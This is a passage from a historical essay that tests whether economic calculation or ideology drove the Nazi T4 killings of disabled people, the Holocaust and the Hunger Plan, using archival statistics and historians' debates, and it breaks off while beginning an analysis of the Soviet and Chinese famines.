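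The book divided German doctors, lawyers and politicians. In the early 1920s, the head of a Protestant home for disabled children in Saxony asked parents whether they would agree to a painless death for their child if experts found the child incurable. Of those who answered, 119 said yes and 43 said no. No Weimar government permitted such killings. The argument was in print for nineteen years, through an inflation and a depression, before anyone in power acted on it, which suggests that it could become policy only under a dictatorship.

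According to Consider the Source New York, an educational site, the Nazi government deepened cuts to asylum budgets that had begun under the Weimar Republic, and patients whom staff considered incurable or unfit for work suffered most. The government also taught the public to think of patients as an expense. Mother Jones' *The Forgotten History of Disabled Children Under Nazism* quotes a school arithmetic problem about an asylum that cost 6 million marks to build. Pupils had to work out how many houses the state could have built for the same money at 15,000 marks each (400), without being asked to consider where the patients would have lived.

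These figures were careless and inconsistent. Another schoolbook problem put the cost of a mentally ill person's care at 4 marks a day, while a filmstrip for the Hitler Youth put it at 35,000 marks over sixteen years, or about 6 marks a day. The filmstrip showed a Black patient and labelled him a foreigner, so it appealed to racism as well as thrift.

Propaganda is weak evidence of motive because propagandists choose whatever will persuade. The organisers' statements to each other are better evidence. Holocaust Centre North's *The Ability to Work* cites a March 1941 statement by Karl Brandt and Philipp Bouhler, the two men named in Hitler's authorisation. They defined the aim as eliminating everyone who could not do productive work even inside an institution. The programme was secret, so they were not trying to persuade the public.

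### Who died and who survived

For decades historians depended heavily on records from post-war trials, where defendants had reason to present the killings as mercy. Hinz-Wessels, Fuchs and colleagues (2005) report in *Zur bürokratischen Abwicklung eines Massenmords* that almost 30,000 patient files then came to light in an archive of the East German security ministry. A Heidelberg research group that included Hohendorf, Maike Rotzoll and Petra Fuchs drew a random sample of 3,000 files. They recorded each patient's diagnosis, length of stay, work, behaviour and need for care, and compared the victims with patients who had survived.

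T4-Denkmal's *Exclusion of adults* summarises research which found that work mattered most to whether a patient survived. Patients who worked productively and without supervision had the highest survival rates, while those who could only do simple jobs, such as plucking horsehair or gluing bags, were in particular danger. Bedridden patients and those whom staff described as restless or disruptive were also less likely to survive. Whether an illness was hereditary had "no significance in practice". Most of the victims were women, chiefly because staff rated their work in the institution below that of men.

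Results from Uchtspringe, an asylum that sent about 1,800 people to the gas chambers, give an idea of the size of the difference.

| Uchtspringe patients | Victims | Survivors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did no work | 54% | 4% |
| Classed as unable to learn | 70% | 5% |

The 4% of survivors who did no work were two children, so the survivor group had only about fifty people, and every adult in it worked. Half of the victims who did no work were also children. But 46% of the victims did some work. The assessors apparently valued work that contributed to the institution's upkeep and gave little weight to simple tasks done under supervision. In an early sample of 185 victims' files, about half the patients did "mechanical" work or were at least quiet, and only 5% did work that staff considered productive.

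In *Kinder und Jugendliche der Landesheil- und Pflegeanstalt Uchtspringe als Opfer*, Bremer (2024) compared victims and survivors under 22 at the Uchtspringe asylum. From age 11, work was again the most important criterion, almost regardless of behaviour. For younger children, the main criterion was whether staff thought they could be educated, which roughly meant whether staff expected them ever to work. Most patients in both groups had the same main diagnosis, congenital feeble-mindedness, so diagnosis cannot explain why some died and others lived.

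*Renaming of Hallervorden–Spatz disease*, an article on a neurologist's links to the killings, counts 30,146 surviving files for 70,273 victims, and the missing ones were probably destroyed during the war. Asylum staff gave the work ratings, and some may have exaggerated them to save people. The programme's leaders suspected this and sent their own doctors to check institutions that listed too many good workers. The possible exaggeration makes the ratings less reliable as descriptions of the patients, but together with the checks it is further evidence that a patient's work rating could decide whether they lived.

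### Work, heredity and race in conflict

These results make it possible to apply the conflict test, which was impossible for most decisions about slavery. The organisers did not select patients according to whether their illness was heritable and whether they might still have children, as they should have if they had mainly wanted to remove hereditary illness from the population. Killing long-term patients also added little to that goal, because people locked in institutions had few chances to become parents and German courts were already ordering sterilisations. Doctors sterilised 350,000 to 400,000 people under the Nazi government. One of them was Ida Marie, a farm worker from Saxony, who was sterilised against her will in 1936. An asylum admitted her two months after the operation, and T4 staff gassed her in July 1941, although she could no longer have children.

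The organisers put race before usefulness, however. Hohendorf points out that from the spring of 1940 they had Jewish patients killed almost without exception because they were Jewish. Being a good worker did not improve a Jewish patient's chances. Holocaust Centre North's general statement that the victims did not die because of their race is wrong for this group. The organisers also put off killing war invalids and the elderly at first because the deaths would have caused political trouble, even though many of these people must have been expensive to look after.

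So the organisers put race above productivity and productivity above heredity. This doesn't prove that they killed to save money, because an official who despised patients as useless would have chosen much the same victims as one who wanted to reduce the asylum budget. The registration form had spaces for patients' race and family history as well as a detailed description of their work. German History in Documents and Images, an online source collection, interprets it as a test of whether someone could be an active member of the national community. Staff often wrote about patients with apparent contempt. In 1938 a senior doctor wrote that Adelheid B., a disabled woman of thirty, was still terribly difficult and disruptive, and added "Life unworthy of life!"

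### The Hartheim statistics

The best-known evidence for the financial motive is a booklet that American investigators found in 1945 at Hartheim Castle, the killing centre near Linz. The booklet lists the dead month by month as people "disinfected" and estimates what the programme would save over the ten years to 1951, in food and in the total cost of care. *Charles H. Dameron Report on Hartheim Euthanasia Institute* names the compiler as "E. Brant" and notes that the booklet gives the correct months for the start and end of the killing there.

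| Claimed saving for 70,273 people | Ten-year total (marks) | Per person | Per person per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 141,775,573.80 | 2,017 | 0.55 |
| All care | about 885,440,000 | 12,600 | 3.45 |

The precision is misleading. A figure of 12,600 marks is exactly 3.50 marks a day for ten years of 360 days, so the compiler seems to have multiplied the number of dead by a flat daily rate and a round number of days, which required no information about individual patients.

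This method overstates the saving. It assumes that every patient would have lived until 1951, in institutions where the authorities were already cutting food. If one patient in ten had died each year from other causes, the patients would have needed at most six and a half years of care on average, and the saving would fall by about a third. Food was only 16% of the larger sum. Much of the rest paid for buildings, heating and staff, and those costs don't fall in proportion when a ward loses a few patients. They do fall if somebody else can use the beds, as happened here. Lifton, in *The Nazi Doctors*, cites an estimate that gassing, starvation and drugs had emptied 93,521 beds by the end of 1941, about a third of all places for the mentally ill.

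The calculation also leaves out the work that patients did, as well as the wages, buses and fuel needed to kill them. Hadamar, one of the six centres, employed 75 to 100 people. Some of the programme's income was only a transfer from other authorities and families. Staff usually dated each death about two weeks late, so the office could go on collecting care fees for patients who were already dead. Hohendorf puts the proceeds at several million marks, which is plausible, since two weeks at 3.50 marks a day for 70,273 people comes to 3.4 million.

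The largest omission is the value of the patients' lives to the patients and their families. By the booklet's figures, the killing produced a net gain only if a day of a patient's life was worth less than 3.50 marks, which is below the poor civil servant's salary of 4 marks a day given in the schoolbook. The compiler left this value out, as Hoche had done, without arguing that it was so low.

### Motive or justification

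The booklet can't have caused the killing, because its compiler finished it at the end of 1942, three years after Hitler's authorisation and more than a year after the main phase ended. If it were the only evidence, the order test would point to a justification written afterwards. But the preference for workers was built into the forms from the start, and it guided later decisions. When the organisers found that the first transports had taken many patients who were fit for work, they changed the procedure and sent doctors to some institutions to select people on the spot. People who only wanted an excuse would have had little reason to adjust the selection to fit the criterion.

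Historians disagree about how far economic motives explain the killings. Götz Aly sees them as a project of experts with economic and demographic aims, who wanted to rid society of people they considered unusable. Henry Friedlander agreed that the main criterion for selection was economic, but he treated the killing of disabled people, Jews and Roma as one programme driven by one ideology. The cover text of Bailer and Wetzel's research collection, *Mass Murder of People with Disabilities and the Holocaust* (2019), gives "racist and economic reasons".

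The small sum involved suggests that saving money was not the main aim. Even the inflated total was 88.5 million marks a year, when Germany was spending tens of billions a year on the war. A government interested only in the budget could have made larger savings without secret gas chambers. Hospital space and labour were scarcer than money in wartime and probably mattered more to the officials involved. The enabling claim fits this evidence best. Eugenic thinking had already marked certain people as worthless, and calculations about work then determined which of them died. But eugenicists judged worth partly by usefulness, so the harmful end was not entirely separate from the calculation.

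### The protests of 1941

Moral objection interrupted the programme, but only after it became public. In July 1940 Theophil Wurm, the Protestant bishop of Württemberg, protested in a letter to the interior minister. He warned that there would be no stopping on this slope, and *Auf dieser schiefen Ebene gibt es kein Halten mehr*, a book about a Hamburg institution, takes its title from that warning. His letter did not stop the killing. T4 staff had killed 35,224 people by the end of that year, according to USHMM's *Hartheim Register*, and they killed about as many again in the first eight months of 1941.

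In early August 1941 the Catholic bishop of Münster, Clemens August von Galen, condemned the killings from the pulpit. He attacked the productivity argument, warning that if the state could kill people for being unproductive, invalids and badly wounded soldiers would be next. On 24 August Hitler ordered an end to the gassing of patients. Hohendorf explains that Hitler did not want to damage public morale, which was already low. Hitler had not accepted a moral limit himself, but enough Germans held one, or feared for their own relatives, to make the killing politically risky.

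It is harder to say how many lives the protest saved. The organisers had planned for about 70,000 deaths and had reached that number, so according to some accounts, they stopped because they had finished. More recent research gives more weight to public unrest, the stalled campaign in the Soviet Union and the air raids on German cities. The organisers also kept their office and went on collecting registration forms, which suggests they expected to resume.

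The killing of disabled children never stopped. Doctors and asylum directors kept killing adults too, using starvation diets and overdoses, and now chose the victims themselves. T4 staff also gassed concentration camp prisoners who could no longer work. According to DÖW, an Austrian archive on resistance and persecution, they gassed 8,000 to 10,000 of these prisoners at Hartheim alone. About 120 of the programme's men went on to build and run extermination camps in Poland. Hohendorf estimates that 300,000 patients died in Germany and the occupied countries, so more than three quarters of these deaths happened outside the programme that Hitler halted.

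Hadamar reopened as a killing centre in August 1942, disguised as an ordinary asylum. By March 1945 its staff had killed 4,411 of the 4,861 patients they admitted, mostly with drugs. The regional authority that ran it spent little on staff and kept receiving the care fees, and it ended the war with a balanced budget.

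## The Holocaust: calculation, bureaucracy and antisemitism

In the T4 killings, being a good worker often saved a patient's life, unless the patient was Jewish. Between 1941 and 1945 the Germans and their allies murdered nearly six million Jews, including many skilled workers whom German war industry badly needed. This is a problem for the strong claim, because planners who cared only about winning the war should have kept those workers alive. Yet critics of instrumental reason rely on the Holocaust more than on any other case. They point to the thousands of officials with no history of violence who helped to kill people by doing ordinary office work.

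### Bauman's argument

In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), Bauman thought that people have a natural reluctance to kill and that modern organisations are good at overcoming it. He rejected the idea that the Holocaust was a relapse into barbarism which more civilisation would have prevented. Few perpetrators were sadists. He quoted an estimate that at most 10% of the men in the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the police and the camps, were abnormal by the usual clinical standards, and added that the SS tried to keep men who were too keen on killing out of the killing units.

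Most of the people who took part never saw a victim. One official drafted the legal definition of a Jew, and another scheduled a train. Each task looked much like ordinary office work. Bauman quotes the historian Raul Hilberg, who wrote that such people "could destroy a whole people by sitting at their desk". Bauman compares these officials to workers in an arms factory who welcome a big new order and sincerely regret the wars fought with the weapons.

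Officials then followed discipline rather than conscience. Weber had written that a civil servant's honour lies in carrying out an order conscientiously even if he thinks it wrong, because his superior bears the responsibility for it. An official who accepts this considers only how well he is doing a task, not whether it is right. Otto Ohlendorf, who commanded one of the mobile killing units in the Soviet Union, told the Nuremberg court that he had surrendered his moral conscience because he was a soldier, and so a cog in a great machine.

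Distance made the killing easier. The mobile units shot people at close range, and their commanders worried about the effect on the men. Bauman attributes the change to gas partly to a wish to keep the killers from seeing their victims die.

He also argued that the Germans used the victims' reasoning against them. They made Jewish councils in the ghettos supply lists, labour and police, and they deported people in stages. Suppose a ghetto holds 100,000 people, and the Germans demand 10,000 and threaten to take 20,000 if the council refuses. Council members who think this is the last demand will comply and believe they have saved 10,000 lives. If the Germans keep repeating the demand and the council reasons the same way each time, the ghetto is empty after ten rounds.

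The council in this example values every life and calculates correctly, but it is mistaken about whether the demands will stop. The Germans took great care to deceive their victims about such facts. The sociologists Robert Fine and David Hirsh, in a chapter of *Rational Choice Theory* (Archer and Tritter, 2000), therefore object to calling the councils rational and the Warsaw ghetto uprising of 1943 irrational. The fighters in Warsaw had realised that the Germans meant to kill everyone, and given that belief, revolt was reasonable too.

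Bauman called modern civilisation a necessary but not sufficient condition of the Holocaust, which is a version of the enabling claim. In the same chapter he went further, concluding that the choice of murder was a product of "routine bureaucratic procedures" and that the killing never clashed with the efficient pursuit of a goal. In his account, Hitler wanted Germany clear of Jews and left the means to his officials, who first pushed Jews to emigrate. After the conquest of Poland they planned a reserve near the town of Nisko, but the German administrators of the area objected. Adolf Eichmann, who later organised the deportations, then spent a year on a scheme to ship Jews to Madagascar, which was hopeless while the British navy controlled the sea. Each conquest also brought more Jews under German rule. In October 1941 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, stopped all emigration, and murder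 became the next means of removing the Jews.

This account doesn't explain why officials who found that they couldn't expel a population turned to murder. They could have dropped the aim or waited until the war was over, as most people would if the only alternative were murder. To kill instead, the Nazi leaders and their officials had to see Jewish lives as having no value or negative value, and that view doesn't come from office procedures.

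Critics also doubt that the Nazi state was as orderly as Bauman's argument requires. Menschenfreund (2010), in *The Holocaust and the Trial of Modernity*, quotes the historian Yehuda Bauer, who described it as a fumbling system of rival fiefdoms. Bauer thought that its unusual efficiency in destroying Jews showed how strongly ideology moved the people in it. Fine and Hirsh point out that several agencies did the same work and spied on each other, and that officials were supposed to act as Hitler would have wished, even without an order. Officials who had to guess Hitler's wishes needed initiative and zeal, which Weber's rule-following civil servant does not need.

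### The wording of a memo

In 1992 Steven Katz, an American scholar of technical writing, published an article about a single Nazi memo. An official named Just wrote it in June 1942 to recommend changes to vehicles in which the SS murdered people. Katz found the memo in the text of *Shoah*, Claude Lanzmann's documentary film. In that English version, the people inside are called "the load", and those already dead are counted as "processed". The memo is competent by the ordinary standards of technical writing, with clear points and a good sense of what its reader wants to know.

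Aristotle taught that a speaker urging a policy argues mainly about whether it is expedient. Katz thought that a technical culture can turn this concern into an "ethic of expediency", in which getting a job done efficiently counts as good in itself and outweighs compassion. Because a person with this ethic holds efficiency as a value, he is closer to Weber's value-rational type than to someone who uses efficient means for an end he hasn't examined.

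In *Rhetorics, Ethics, Poetics*, an interview for the article's twenty-fifth anniversary, Katz and Stephens discuss the criticism it received. Katz had used an incomplete English translation, the only one he could get at the time. His doctoral student Mark Ward later read the longer German original and saw in it a concern for the safety of the men in the killing squads as well. If Ward is right, the memo's author gave full weight to the killers' welfare and none to the victims', as in the earlier example where planners count group A and ignore group B.

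The memo was also written months after the mass killing had begun, so it is evidence of how technicians carried out the policy but little evidence of why anyone adopted it. Katz himself took up the role of ideology in his sequel, *Aristotle's Rhetoric, Hitler's Program, and the Ideological Problem of Praxis*. He argued that ideology shapes what a community regards as sensible reasoning about ends, and he used Nazi propaganda as his example.

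### Economists and "surplus" people

In Bauman's account, officials worked out how to reach an aim that Hitler had set. In a 1991 book later published in English as *Architects of Annihilation*, the German historians Götz Aly and Susanne Heim argued that economists and population experts had supplied much of the aim as well. According to a review by Noakes (2004), Aly and Heim explained Auschwitz by "utilitarian goals" and treated racial hatred as secondary. The experts wanted a productive Europe under German control and thought the continent had too many people.

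A simple example illustrates their theory of overpopulation. Suppose ten people harvest 100 sacks of grain from a piece of land, but six could bring in the same harvest. If the other four leave, output per head rises from 10 sacks to almost 17, although the harvest is no larger. Output per head rises by the same amount whether the four find factory jobs, emigrate or die, so the calculation alone can't show that they should be killed.

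The experts thought that Poland had millions of such surplus peasants, who could not easily move into trade or crafts because Jews with small businesses dominated both. They reasoned that if the Germans removed the Jews, some Polish peasants could take over their trades, and the farms the peasants left behind would produce more per head for Germany. The experts had already seen something similar in Vienna in 1938, where the young economists Rudolf Gater and Walter Emmerich helped to close hundreds of Jewish businesses or hand them to "Aryan" competitors, and presented this as a cure for inefficient small trade (Cesarani, 2003, *Architects of Annihilation by Götz Aly & Susanne Heim*).

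In occupied Poland the Germans shut the Jews in ghettos, and economists complained that the ghettos would never earn enough to pay for their food. Feeding a ghetto was a recurring cost, while the cost of sending its people to a death camp was "incurred only once". Aly and Heim argue that this calculation led to the gas chambers.

They also compared the experts' thinking to the development economics of the years after 1945, "leaving aside the method used". If the comparison is sound, it counts against blaming the theory, because post-war economists used the same theory of surplus farm labour for a different objective, and the people they classed as surplus lived. These economists mostly recommended building factories and moving those people into them.

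### The Hunger Plan of May 1941

The plan for feeding the German army in the Soviet Union is better evidence for Aly and Heim's argument. On 2 May 1941, seven weeks before the invasion, senior officials agreed that the whole army would have to live off Soviet food by the third year of the war, and recorded that tens of millions of people would starve as a result. Guidelines issued later that month explained the reasoning. Farms in Ukraine and the south grew more grain than local people ate, and the cities and forest regions farther north depended on the surplus. Germany could take this surplus by cutting those cities and regions off.

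Reiss (1995), in *Gotz Aly and Susanne Heim. Vordenker der Vernichtung*, puts the planned deaths at twenty to thirty million and mentions that the Germans worked out how much ammunition starvation would save. The calculation came before the deaths, and the planners based their expected death toll on it. But they made it after Hitler had decided to invade, and they assumed that Soviet lives didn't count. The officials could have spread the shortage across Europe, including Germany. They protected German rations because they remembered the hunger and revolution of 1918, and they relied on Nazi doctrine to decide which people could go without.

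The plan did not work as designed because the army had too few men to seal off whole regions, townspeople walked to the villages to barter for food, and German commanders needed local workers and had to feed them. The Germans could starve only people they had already enclosed. About three million Soviet prisoners of war died in German hands in 1941–42, most of them from hunger and neglect, and close to a million civilians died in besieged Leningrad. Together, these deaths came to roughly four million, about a fifth of the lower planned figure.

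At the end of October 1941, after the expected quick victory had not come, Hitler decided to use Soviet prisoners to relieve a labour shortage in Germany. Their rations improved somewhat and their death rate fell during 1942, too late for most of the men captured in the first months. Their treatment changed when the calculation changed, as the strong claim predicts. The labour shortage had much less effect on the treatment of Jews.

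### Objections to the planners' theory

It is far less certain that the experts influenced the decision to murder the Jews. Reiss found no direct evidence in the book connecting the experts' papers to political leaders' decisions. He thought it just as likely that the experts wrote their plans afterwards, to give the policy a respectable justification. The order test therefore can't support Aly and Heim here the way it does for the Hunger Plan.

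Reiss also noticed that the argument about productivity was circular. Jews in the ghettos were poor and out of work because the Germans had taken their businesses and locked them in. An economist who reported that a ghetto cost more than it earned was measuring the effects of persecution. Reiss also asked why, if technical language had made murder seem routine, the Nazis gave some orders only by word of mouth and destroyed others. The same question applies to the memo that Katz studied, whose author would hardly have needed a word like "load" if he had thought there was nothing to hide.

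The American historian Christopher Browning, who had studied how the Germans ran the ghettos, replied in 1992 that Aly and Heim had misread the economists' role. In Warsaw and Łódź, some German officials were content to let the Jews starve, and others wanted to put them to work so that the ghettos could pay for their own food. By 1941 the officials who favoured work had mostly prevailed, with economists on their side, and Łódź was turning into a large workshop for the German army. On Browning's reading, the ghettos' deficit was a reason to employ Jews. The order to kill them came from above and destroyed a workforce that local managers had only just organised.

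The historian Dan Diner studied the Holocaust from the perspective of the Jewish councils. Many council leaders hoped that the Germans would not kill people who made their uniforms and boots. This would have been a sensible strategy against an enemy who followed his economic interest, but the Germans killed these workers anyway. Diner concluded that the killing conflicted with ordinary utility and that the economic arguments in German files were largely rationalisations. If he is right, Bauman's point about the victims needs correcting, because the councils went wrong partly by assuming the Germans were more economically rational than they were.

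Another objection is that Aly and Heim drew too sharp a line between rational experts and irrational racists. Noakes cites Ulrich Herbert's research on the nationalist students who later ran the SS security service, who regarded their racism as a scientific principle for strengthening the nation rather than as a feeling. Herbert has also argued that ideology took priority when the demand for Jewish labour clashed with the aim of annihilation. Isabel Heinemann studied the SS examiners who decided which people in Poland could become German, and found that they succeeded in putting racial criteria ahead of economic ones. The examiners would accept some members of almost any other group, but never Jews or Gypsies.

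Housden's 1995 survey of the debate, *Population, economics and genocide*, is subtitled "Aly and Heim versus all-comers", which suggests how widely their book was disputed. Cesarani reports that Aly and Heim both later came to treat Nazi racism as more of an independent force. In a new book in 1995, Aly gave the economists a marginal role and focused on Himmler, Eichmann and their colleagues.

Aly's new explanation began with resettlement. Hundreds of thousands of ethnic Germans were arriving from territories that the Soviet Union had occupied, and Himmler wanted homes for them in annexed western Poland. His men drove out Poles and Jews to make room, and the districts that received the deportees filled up. Officials then looked for more drastic ways to get rid of the Jews. In this version, the officials were still calculating how to solve a problem of space and transport, but they had created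 that problem by sorting people according to race.

### Believers who ran businesses

The SS owned quarries, brickworks and other firms, and it worked camp prisoners to death in them. Michael Thad Allen, whose research appears in *Forced and Slave Labor in Nazi-Dominated Europe* (Hayes, Allen and colleagues, 2004), found that the managers of these firms were committed Nazis who put ideology ahead of profit, even though one would expect them to be the most likely to kill for profit.

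One of them, Kurt Wisselinck, intervened at the Gross-Rosen camp in March 1944 because SS apprentices had complained that prisoners were getting leftover potatoes. About one prisoner in ten was dying each year, and local managers had said that extra food might help production. Wisselinck wrote reports, compiled statistics and demanded the "rationalization" of the kitchen to stop this from happening again. He used the language of efficiency, but the rule he was enforcing made the quarry less efficient. In another memorandum that spring, he described the SS companies as a way of living out socialism for the good of the German people.

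Oswald Pohl, who headed the SS businesses, wrote in 1941 that their cultural goals sometimes forced them to run at a loss for years, and he seemed proud of it. The SS managers' great project was to build settlements for Germans in the conquered East. Early in 1942 they sent Himmler an estimate of 20 to 30 billion marks, which he crossed out and replaced with 80 to 120 billion. Germany's industrial investment that year was 5.9 billion, so in the middle of a world war Himmler wanted to spend fourteen to twenty times as much on farms and villages. These men kept accounts, drew up budgets and admired technology, but they were value-rational in Weber's sense, meaning that they pursued goals because they believed in them, whatever the consequences.

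Private companies fit the strong claim better. In the same volume, Peter Hayes notes that forced labour often failed to pay for itself. The builders of a Nazi congress hall in Nuremberg calculated in 1941 that prisoners of war cost them more than free German workers to pile stone. At the chemical company IG Farben's factory near Auschwitz, a huge force of slave labourers did only about 15% of the construction. Hayes warns that these cases may not be typical. He explains the companies' behaviour by politics, because a firm that accepted forced labourers proved that it was doing its utmost to meet the government's targets, and so protected its monopoly on some product. A manager could reason this way without hating anyone. He could do so only because the state had already made the prisoners available and would not punish him for what happened to them.

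### When labour and ideology conflicted

In the autumn of 1941 Hinrich Lohse, who governed the occupied Baltic region, asked Berlin whether he should kill Jews regardless of age, sex and usefulness to the economy. He was thinking of the army's need for skilled arms workers. Berlin replied, in a passage Noakes quotes, that economic considerations were "fundamentally irrelevant".

A year later General Curt von Gienanth, the army commander in occupied central Poland, protested against the removal of Jewish workers. The region's roughly one million industrial workers included 300,000 Jews, about 100,000 of whom were skilled. His superiors soon removed him from his post. Himmler let some of the Jewish workers live in SS camps for the time being, but said that they too would disappear one day, as Hitler wished. In November 1943 SS and police units shot about 42,000 Jews from labour camps around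 Lublin in two days, including people who worked for the SS's own companies. Prisoners had recently revolted at two death camps, so Himmler also had a security motive, but he could have transferred or guarded these workers, as he did with other prisoners he distrusted.

According to the historian Saul Friedländer, whom Menschenfreund cites, the murder of the Jews was a net loss to the German war economy, even counting the property the Germans stole. The killing continued despite this loss, which fits the fanaticism explanation and not the strong claim.

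The deportation from Rhodes is a simpler case. Cesarani mentions 1,200 Jews the Germans shipped from the island to Auschwitz just to kill them, though most counts are nearer 1,700. Rhodes had no surplus peasants to resettle and no ghetto to feed. The Germans took these people by sea to the Greek mainland and then by train across Europe in the summer of 1944, when the Soviet army had already reached Poland. They also robbed the deportees, but they could have done that without removing them from the island.

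The Hungarian deportations of the same year are harder to interpret. Between mid-May and early July 1944, German and Hungarian officials deported some 437,000 Jews, almost all of them to Auschwitz. Labour was part of the reason, because Hitler had agreed that spring to bring in 100,000 Hungarian Jews to build bomb-proof aircraft factories. But if he had wanted only workers, the officials could have selected fit adults in Hungary. Instead, they deported whole families for ideological reasons. The SS murdered about three quarters of the people on arrival and kept others alive for a time because Germany needed labour. After foreign governments put pressure on the Hungarian regent, Miklós Horthy, he withdrew his cooperation, and the deportations stopped in July while most of the Jews of Budapest were still in the city.

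### Trains, budgets and shootings

The economic historian Adam Tooze checked the numbers and found, in *What fires burned at Auschwitz?* (2025), that deporting Jews used very little of Germany's transport. This is evidence against the claim, often made by writers who stress Nazi fanaticism, that Germany took trains from its armies for the deportations.

| | Used for the killing | For comparison |
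| --- | --- | --- |
| Trains | About 2,000 for all long-distance deportations to the camps | 33,000 to prepare the invasion of the Soviet Union, February to June 1941 |
| Goods wagons per day | About 150 to Treblinka at its peak | About 120,000 on the whole German railway |
| Investment in marks | About 20 million in the Auschwitz camp complex | Perhaps 600 million in IG Farben's factory nearby |

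The railways are much weaker evidence that Nazi leaders put murder ahead of victory than the killing of workers is. At its busiest, the Treblinka death camp took about one eighth of 1% of the wagons the railway sent out each day. On the line past the camp, three trains a day carried victims and thirty to forty carried supplies for the army. The SS had no priority, and in the winter of 1942–43 it temporarily lost all its trains so that soldiers could go home for Christmas. The Hungarian deportations needed fewer than three trains a day, so they can't have held up the army much.

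Tooze also criticises the familiar picture of Auschwitz as an advanced modern factory. He describes it as a ramshackle set of wooden barracks and crude installations beside a busy railway. One of its crematoria cost about as much as a heavy tank. If he is right, the Holocaust required some ordinary administration but not the advanced technology that Bauman attributes to it.

The picture also leaves out many of the dead. Fine and Hirsh estimate that the Germans shot about two million Jews and killed about 3.5 million in camps, and that another half a million died of hunger, disease and exhaustion in the ghettos or in random terror and reprisals. About one victim in three was therefore shot, usually close to home and face to face with the killers.

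Browning studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, a shooting unit made up largely of middle-aged men from Hamburg. Before its first massacre, in the Polish town of Józefów in 1942, the commander told the men that nobody had to take part. About a dozen stepped out at once and others dropped out later, but around 80% shot women and children at close range. Browning found that political indoctrination had mattered less to them than conformity and the fear of looking weak. This supports Bauman's view that ordinary men could commit such killings, but not his view that they needed an office and a long chain of intermediaries to get over their reluctance. Their officers appealed to duty more than to efficiency, telling them that overcoming their disgust was a sign of moral strength.

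### What administration added

The enabling claim could be true even if hatred was the motive, because administration and calculation may have increased the number of deaths. In *Modernity and the Holocaust*, a 1997 review essay with the same title as Bauman's book, Moses accepts that instrumental reason helps to explain how the Germans could easily separate Jews from their neighbours and murder them, but he denies that it explains why they wanted to. Other industrial countries had similar railways, professions and civil services and attempted nothing like it. Moses adds that the wish to exterminate in Rwanda did not seem to come from anything specifically modern.

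Administration mattered more in some places than in others. The Jews of France, the Netherlands and Hungary lived among much larger non-Jewish populations, in countries where Germany had relatively few police. To kill them, the Germans needed registers, cooperative local officials and train timetables. Trains carried about three million people to their deaths, and it is hard to see how pogroms could have reached most of them. In the occupied Soviet Union, the killers could drive to a town, round up its Jews and shoot them the same day. The shootings also required someone to assign men and ammunition, but far fewer of these deaths depended on the long chains of paperwork that Bauman describes.

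Economic calculation also kept some people alive for a while. About 70,000 Jews in the Łódź ghetto outlived most of the Jews of Warsaw by two years because German officials wanted the goods they made. In August 1944, when the Soviet army was about 120 kilometres from Łódź, the Germans sent nearly all of them to Auschwitz.

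## Collective farming and famine in the Soviet Union and China

The Soviet famine of 1932–33 and the Chinese famine of 1959–61 each killed more people than the German Hunger Plan, and they happened in peacetime, under governments that had promised their peasants a better life. In both countries officials worked out how much grain each region could spare, then took it to feed the cities and pay for industry. These famines seem at first to fit the strong claim better than the Holocaust does, because the planners wanted output and most had no wish to kill anyone.

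### Scott's four elements

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, is the best-known general account of such disasters. It begins with forestry in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials thought of a forest mainly as a yearly revenue from timber. They ignored grazing, fodder and medicinal bark, which brought the state no money, and then managed real forests to fit this simplified picture. Governments simplified society in a similar way, with permanent surnames, land registers and standard weights. Scott calls the result legibility, meaning that central officials can see what there is to tax or conscript. A collective farm with one harvest and one store is far more legible than a hundred households with their own barns.

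Scott's second element is high modernism, an extreme confidence that experts can redesign society on scientific lines. He regards it as a faith whose followers claimed the authority of science without its skepticism. The third is an authoritarian state willing to use force, and the fourth is a civil society too weak to resist, often after war or revolution. "All four are necessary for a full-fledged disaster", he writes. Legibility makes large schemes possible, high modernism makes people want them, and an authoritarian state can force them through when society can't resist. Without the last two elements, governments can use the same registers for public health and poor relief, and planners who have to bargain with organised citizens may produce useful reforms.

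Scott also explains that the schemes fail to meet even their planners' goals, because any plan leaves out most of what people do to make things work. Workers can nearly halt a factory by following every rule exactly, because production depends on improvisations that nobody wrote down. Planners who suppress such local knowledge therefore damage production.

*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* objects that Scott's four elements are not equally to blame. It likens his list to blaming a wildfire on dry brush, a long drought, strong winds and an arsonist, with the authoritarian state as the arsonist. Scholars also dispute how typical Scott's examples are. For the strong claim, though, high modernism is the more important element, because the claim already assumes that the planners have power over their victims. Scott adds that they also need a dogma. The two famines can help to show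 whether wanting grain was enough without one.

### How the Soviet state collected grain

The Bolsheviks had already taken grain by force during the civil war, and peasants had responded by sowing about 35% less in 1921 than in 1916. Some five million people died in the famine that followed. Lenin then allowed peasants to sell their crops under the New Economic Policy. When peasants later held back grain because manufactured goods cost too much, Stalin again took it by force.

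From late 1929, Soviet officials pushed peasants into collective farms and exiled about two million who resisted. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over. Between 1929 and 1932 the number of horses fell by 42% and the number of cattle by 40%, which deprived the farms of draught power and manure. Families also lost livestock they could once have eaten after a bad harvest.

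The first five-year plan, published in 1928, gave each province a production target and a procurement target, the amount of grain it had to deliver. Planners meant to leave peasants enough food to keep working. But the plan assumed rapid growth, and the harvest of 1931 was poor. News of starvation reached Moscow, but the government did not lower procurement, and hungry peasants ate the seed they needed for the next crop. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) reconstructs the true harvests from formerly secret records, because the published figures were inflated.

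| Ukrainian harvest | Harvested (million tons) | Taken by the state (million tons) | Share taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1930 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 33% |
| 1931 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 43% |
| 1932 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 46% |

The state took less grain in 1932 than before, but a larger share of a much smaller harvest. That left rural Ukraine with about 0.5 kg of grain per person per day, when official Soviet guidelines implied a need for 0.78 kg. If the state had taken nothing, rural people would have had 1.01 kg. If it had taken only enough to feed Ukraine's own towns, everyone in Ukraine would have had 0.79 kg, and people in the other republics would have had about 1 kg without any Ukrainian grain. A 5% loss in transport would have put Ukraine below the guideline amount, but that amount allowed for hard physical work, and people can survive on less.

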